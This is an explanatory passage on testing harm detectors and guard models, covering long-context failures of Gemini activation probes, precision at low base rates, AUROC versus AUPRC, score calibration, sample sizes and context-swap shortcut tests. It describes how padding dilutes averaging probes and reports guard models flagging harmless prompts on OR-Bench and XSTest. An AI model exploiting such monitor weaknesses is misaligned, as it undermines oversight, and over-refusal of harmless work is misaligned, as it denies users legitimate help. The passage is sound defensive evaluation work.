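Long context alone can also make a detector fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that use the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

The simplest probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages the scores:

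score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j,

where n is the number of tokens, x_j is the model's internal state at token j, and w is a set of learned weights. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +1.5 and the probe catches the request. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.98 and the probe misses it, although the request is exactly the same.

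Training on long prompts is the obvious remedy and the one closest to context mixing. Kramár and colleagues found that it cost over ten times as much for similar results, so they changed the probe instead. One of their designs, MultiMax, has several sets of weights and uses only the highest token score from each, which stops harmless text from diluting the signal. But using the maximum also makes long harmless prompts more likely to trigger the probe. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a misleadingly high score, a 100-token prompt would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 10,000-token prompt about a 63% chance.

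Another design takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens, using learned weights, and keeps the highest average. With equal weights, ten tokens of the harmful request would still average +4, while a run with one harmless token scoring +5 and nine tokens scoring −1 would average only −0.4.

This second design performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain reduced errors further, though the error bars are wide. The probe's design was not enough for every kind of new input, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation also requires varied training data. Their training data included attacks spread over several turns and harmless conversations that resemble them. Their methods did not greatly reduce the success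 of attackers who adapt to the detector.

A guard model that reads the whole input has no such averaging step to replace, so its developers may have more reason to paste harmful passages into long documents. They would also need harmless documents of the same lengths, with harmless passages pasted in, because otherwise the model could learn to treat length as a sign of harm.

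## How can a detector be tested for rare harm and for shortcuts?

A test for rare harm needs tens of thousands of harmless messages from real traffic, because even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. A test for shortcuts places the same harmful content in different contexts. A single score on a balanced test set can hide both kinds of failure.

### Precision at a low base rate

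Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful messages (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 messages of each kind, it flags 900 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 98.9%. On the running corpus, which has 100 harmful messages and 99,900 harmless ones, it flags 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is 8.3%.

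If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If 0.1% of inputs are harmful and a detector catches 90% of them, its false positive rate must be at most 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct, and at most 0.01% for 90% to be correct.

Balanced accuracy is 94.5% on both sets. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overestimate a system's usefulness for this reason.

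Some guard-model test sets contain more harmful prompts than harmless ones, which inflates precision even more. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its model, LR-Guard, had 99.03% precision, 96.70% recall and a 9.05% false positive rate on the WildJailbreak test set. These figures imply that about nine in ten of the prompts were harmful. At the corpus's base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.1%. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, since WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resemble attacks.

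The same calculation applies to the best classifier that Mishra and colleagues trained, a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3. It had a precision of 74.9% and a recall of 87.6% on test data in which 3.56% of pairs were harmful, so its false positive rate was about 1.1%. If only 0.1% of pairs were harmful, its precision would fall to 7.5%.

F1 combines precision and recall, so it also depends on the base rate. The example detector's F1 is 94% on the balanced set and 15% on the corpus. *PGuard* (2026), a report on an Alibaba guardrail that uses the protected model's internal states, gives an average F1 of 83.6% for text prompts. It is hard to tell from an average like this how many flags would be correct in real traffic.

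Low precision matters less when a flag only triggers a second check. PGuard can pass flagged content to a separate, slower guard model. Suppose the slower model reviews the example detector's 1,089 flags, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful messages and 50 harmless ones, a precision of 62%. But if both models relied on the forum's slang, the second would confirm many more of the first one's false alarms.

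### AUROC and AUPRC

Precision, recall and the false positive rate all depend on the threshold. Two common measures summarise performance over all thresholds:

- AUROC, the ranking accuracy used in earlier examples, is the area under a curve of recall against the false positive rate. Random scores give 0.5 at any base rate.
- AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 on the corpus.

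Many researchers prefer AUPRC when one class is rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for cases where false alarms must stay a limited share of detections. In an extreme example, detector A ranks 98 of the corpus's 100 harmful messages above every harmless one and places the other two at random. Detector B ranks all 100 just below the top 1% of harmless messages. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but their AUPRCs are about 0.98 and 0.05. Detector A can catch 98 harmful messages without a false alarm, while detector B raises 999 false alarms before it catches any.

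McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They prove that the two measures differ in which ranking mistakes they penalise most, and argue that the choice should depend on the detector's use instead of the class imbalance. Take ten messages, two of them harmful, ranked from most to least suspicious:

| Ranks of the two harmful messages | AUROC | AUPRC |
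|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Moving either harmful message up one place improves AUROC equally. AUPRC improves over seven times as much when the message moves to the top.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when models are compared without a particular use in mind, or when missed cases are worse than false alarms. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are worse and fairness between groups is not a concern. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

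Their fairness objection also applies to shortcuts. They prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises AUPRC most is within the group with the higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in one version, worsened the ranking within the 1% group. The effect was mild on real datasets, where the groups' base rates differed less. In the corpus, harm is 80 times as common on the gaming forum as elsewhere, so selecting by AUPRC could favour a detector that improves only on forum messages.

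AUPRC is also hard to compare between test sets with different class ratios. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers at several ratios. At one point on the same classifier's ROC curve, precision fell from 87% with 9 negatives per positive to 39% with 99 negatives per positive. AUPRC fell too, while AUROC stayed the same. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by the base rate, did not make the results comparable.

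Others accept this limitation but still prefer AUPRC for some purposes. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, uses average precision, which is closely related to AUPRC, as its main measure because it is sensitive to the top of the ranking, where a screening tool operates. In *Resolving power*, Beam (2023) found in simulations that AUROC was generally better at distinguishing classifiers of similar quality, but AUPRC was better for strong classifiers and rare outcomes. Comparisons between good harm detectors often meet these conditions.

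An operator who knows how many false alarms are tolerable doesn't need the full area under either curve. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a maximum false positive rate. Their example limit of 10% would allow 9,990 false alarms on the corpus, so a harm detector needs a much lower limit. *PSA*, a forum post about classifiers that detect misaligned AI, asks researchers to report recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. At 0.1%, or about 100 false alarms on the corpus, detector A's recall is 98% and detector B's is zero. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is probably the most useful single figure for a harm detector, because it doesn't change with the base rate and relates directly to the reviewers' workload.

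### Correcting scores for the base rate

Training on balanced data inflates a detector's probabilities, but an operator can reverse this with Bayes' rule. If s is the score from a detector trained on equal numbers of both classes, the corrected probability is

p = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of 0.89%.

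| Score after balanced training | Probability of harm at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.89% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

The operator would need a threshold of 0.999 to flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not. They could not apply this threshold if the software rounded scores to two decimal places.

The correction depends on the class proportions in training. Mishra and colleagues resampled their data to be 20% harmful instead of 50%, so a score of 0.9 from a detector trained on that data would correspond to a 3.5% probability of harm at the corpus's base rate. Different kinds of harm also have different base rates, which is a reason to set separate thresholds. PGuard allows a threshold for each category and calibrates prompts separately from responses.

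Changing only the threshold, like adjusting logits after training, does not alter how the detector ranks inputs or which features it learned. AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a given false positive rate therefore stay the same, and a detector that scores forum jokes above real threats from outside the forum will still do so.

An operator can check the corrected probabilities by having people label messages from real traffic whose probabilities fall in a narrow range. Among 1,000 messages with corrected probabilities between 5% and 10%, about 50 to 100 should be harmful. If only 10 are, the probabilities are still too high.

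### How many examples does a test need?

A test with no false alarms only puts an upper limit on the false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless messages is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. If the test produces one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 47,000 messages.

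Published tests are usually much smaller. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested several guardrails on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 1,000 from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. JBShield, a jailbreak detector, rejected none of the OR-Bench prompts. Its true false-alarm rate on such prompts could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300 false alarms on a corpus of 100,000. Llama Guard rejected 11 of the AlpacaEval prompts, or 1.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.4%. On a corpus of the same size, those rates would produce roughly 800 to 2,400 false alarms.

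Measuring the false positive rate requires many messages but few human labels. Almost all random traffic is harmless, so people only have to check the messages the detector flags. In 30,000 messages like those in the corpus, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag about 30, 27 of them harmful.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires harmful examples. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those in each test:

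| Harmful test examples | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87–93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful messages, its true recall could be as low as 97%. The first row applies to the corpus's ten harmful messages from outside the forum. Finding 100 such messages by random sampling would require checking about a million messages.

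Searching with keywords or an older detector would be quicker, but it would probably overstate recall because it would favour harmful messages that are easy to find. The intervals assume independent messages, so they are too narrow if many come from the same few threads or authors.

### Swapping the context of a message

Image researchers test for background shortcuts by separating objects from their scenery, as in the Background Challenge. A developer can do the same with a harmful passage and the thread around it:

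| Test | Passage | Thread | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | Harmful | None | Recall |
| Context alone | Replaced with a harmless one | Original | False positive rate |
| Same-source swap | Harmful | Another thread from the same source | Recall |
| Other-source swap | Harmful | A thread from a different source | Recall |

The context gap is recall in the same-source swap minus recall in the other-source swap. The subtraction should cancel most of the effect of splicing, as with the background gap for images.

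Suppose a detector catches 84 of the corpus's 90 harmful forum messages in their original threads, 81 when they are spliced into other forum threads, and 54 when they are spliced into threads from elsewhere. Splicing itself accounts for three of the lost detections. The other 27 are the context gap, which is 30 percentage points, so the detector relies heavily on the surrounding forum thread.

As with spliced training examples, people have to check every label after the swap. The test works best with passages that are harmful in almost any context. Because the swap leaves the forum's slang inside the message, it doesn't test whether the detector relies on that slang. To test for this, the developer could rewrite each harmful message in plain language and rewrite harmless ones in the same way as a control.

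Tests that edit a detector's input need controls, because the detector may react to any edit. When Feng and colleagues inserted refusal phrases into harmful responses, they also inserted phrases unrelated to refusal. If both kinds of phrase changed a guard model's judgements equally often, the changes would be due to the added text in general rather than to the refusal. Their main measure counts a response as a failure if any of three phrases flips the judgement, so the failure rates it gives are at least as high as the rate for any single phrase.

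A test should also compare false positive rates across groups. Suppose a detector flags 1.5% of harmless forum messages and 0.2% of harmless messages from elsewhere. In the corpus, that means 150 false alarms on the forum and 180 elsewhere. Forum users write 10% of the harmless messages but receive 45% of the false alarms, a disparity that isn't visible in the overall false positive rate of 0.33%.

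The prompt-only runs by Mishra and colleagues are close to a context-alone test. Given only the prompt, four of the five fine-tuned classifiers still had a precision of 46% to 49%, compared with 58% to 64% when also given the response. More than half of the interactions these four would have blocked from the prompt alone were therefore safe. This result doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on a shortcut, because a prompt provides some real evidence about the response.

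A stricter test on the same data is whether a classifier can separate safe and harmful responses to the same prompt. At least one of the seven responding models gave a harmful response to 509 prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, so about 490 prompts have both kinds of response. The classifier can't use the prompt to separate them, but it could still use the responding model's style, so evaluators should check for that too.

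### HateCheck and false-alarm suites

Each functional test checks one ability of a detector, using short examples with clear labels. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for hate speech detectors, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen cover different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other 11 use harmless text that resembles hate, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from a hateful case.

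Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates that name one of seven groups, so a developer can compare results between groups. Five people checked each case, and Röttger and colleagues removed those without clear agreement. They tested two detectors based on BERT and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. Selected accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | Correct label | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
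|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Letters replaced with numbers | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Neutral statements naming a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective caught every direct threat but flagged 84% of the messages that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja did well on the harmless tests mainly because it flagged very little. The tests are therefore informative only in pairs, one hateful and one harmless. Overall accuracy is a poor summary because a detector that flagged everything would score 68.8%.

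The results date from 2020, and detectors have changed a lot since. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. HateCheck's cases average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so they can show whether a detector relies on a group's name or an insult, but not whether it relies on a forum thread. HateCheck also leaves out humour and other cases where people disagree about the label.

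Newer suites test guard models on harmless prompts that look dangerous. The results for 2026 vary widely:

- On XSTest, the guard model Arbiter flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).
- On OR-Bench, Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of the prompts in the *HE-Guardrail* tests.
- Also on OR-Bench, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that 35% of 400 prompts got no answer from a system with an eight-billion-parameter guard model, with a 95% interval of 30% to 40%.

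The two OR-Bench figures don't measure the same thing, because the 35% includes prompts that the protected language model refused by itself. On a separate set of 100 harmless prompts, that model refused 8% with no guard, and adding the guard raised the total to 26%. The studies may also have used different guard models and different samples of OR-Bench.

A suite's false positive rate doesn't measure the rate on ordinary traffic either. If 2% of the harmless messages in the corpus resembled XSTest prompts, a 4.8% error rate on them would cause about 96 false alarms. The other 98% could cause many more, even at a much lower error rate.

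As with HateCheck, a low false positive rate is only useful alongside the miss rate. *TRACE* (2026) compared both rates for 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models consistently had much higher false positive rates than miss rates. Only a few of the 18 models balanced the two reasonably well.

### Choosing a detector without group labels

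Choosing between versions of a detector by worst-group accuracy requires validation data with group labels. Some of these labels need no annotation, because messages usually come with a source, a date and a length. An operator can then compare the versions' recall on each group, with every version set to the same overall false positive rate so that none scores higher just by flagging more.

Other cues may be unknown or unlabelled. LaBonte and colleagues tested two measures that need no group labels: worst-class accuracy, which worked well in their experiments, and the bias-unsupervised validation score. Selecting by the validation score led to the best balancing method on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds it led to plain oversampling, whose worst-group accuracy was 1.2 points below the best method's.

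These results are encouraging, but the choice was only between a few ways of balancing the data. In the corpus, the detector with the highest worst-class accuracy could still be one that relies on the forum.

A developer with harmful examples from several sources could instead leave out one source at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing one. This requires a record of where each message came from, but no labels for the cue. It wouldn't work for the corpus, because only ten harmful messages would remain for training without the forum. A developer could also have a language model tag validation messages by topic, tone and the groups they mention, then sort the messages provisionally by tag.

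Testing many small groups creates a different problem, because the worst result may be due to chance. Suppose a detector's true recall is 90% in each of ten groups, and each group has 20 harmful test examples. The lowest of the ten measured recalls would average about 79%. Choosing a detector by its lowest measured recall would then depend mostly on luck, so the developer should use fewer, larger groups and test the chosen detector again on new messages.
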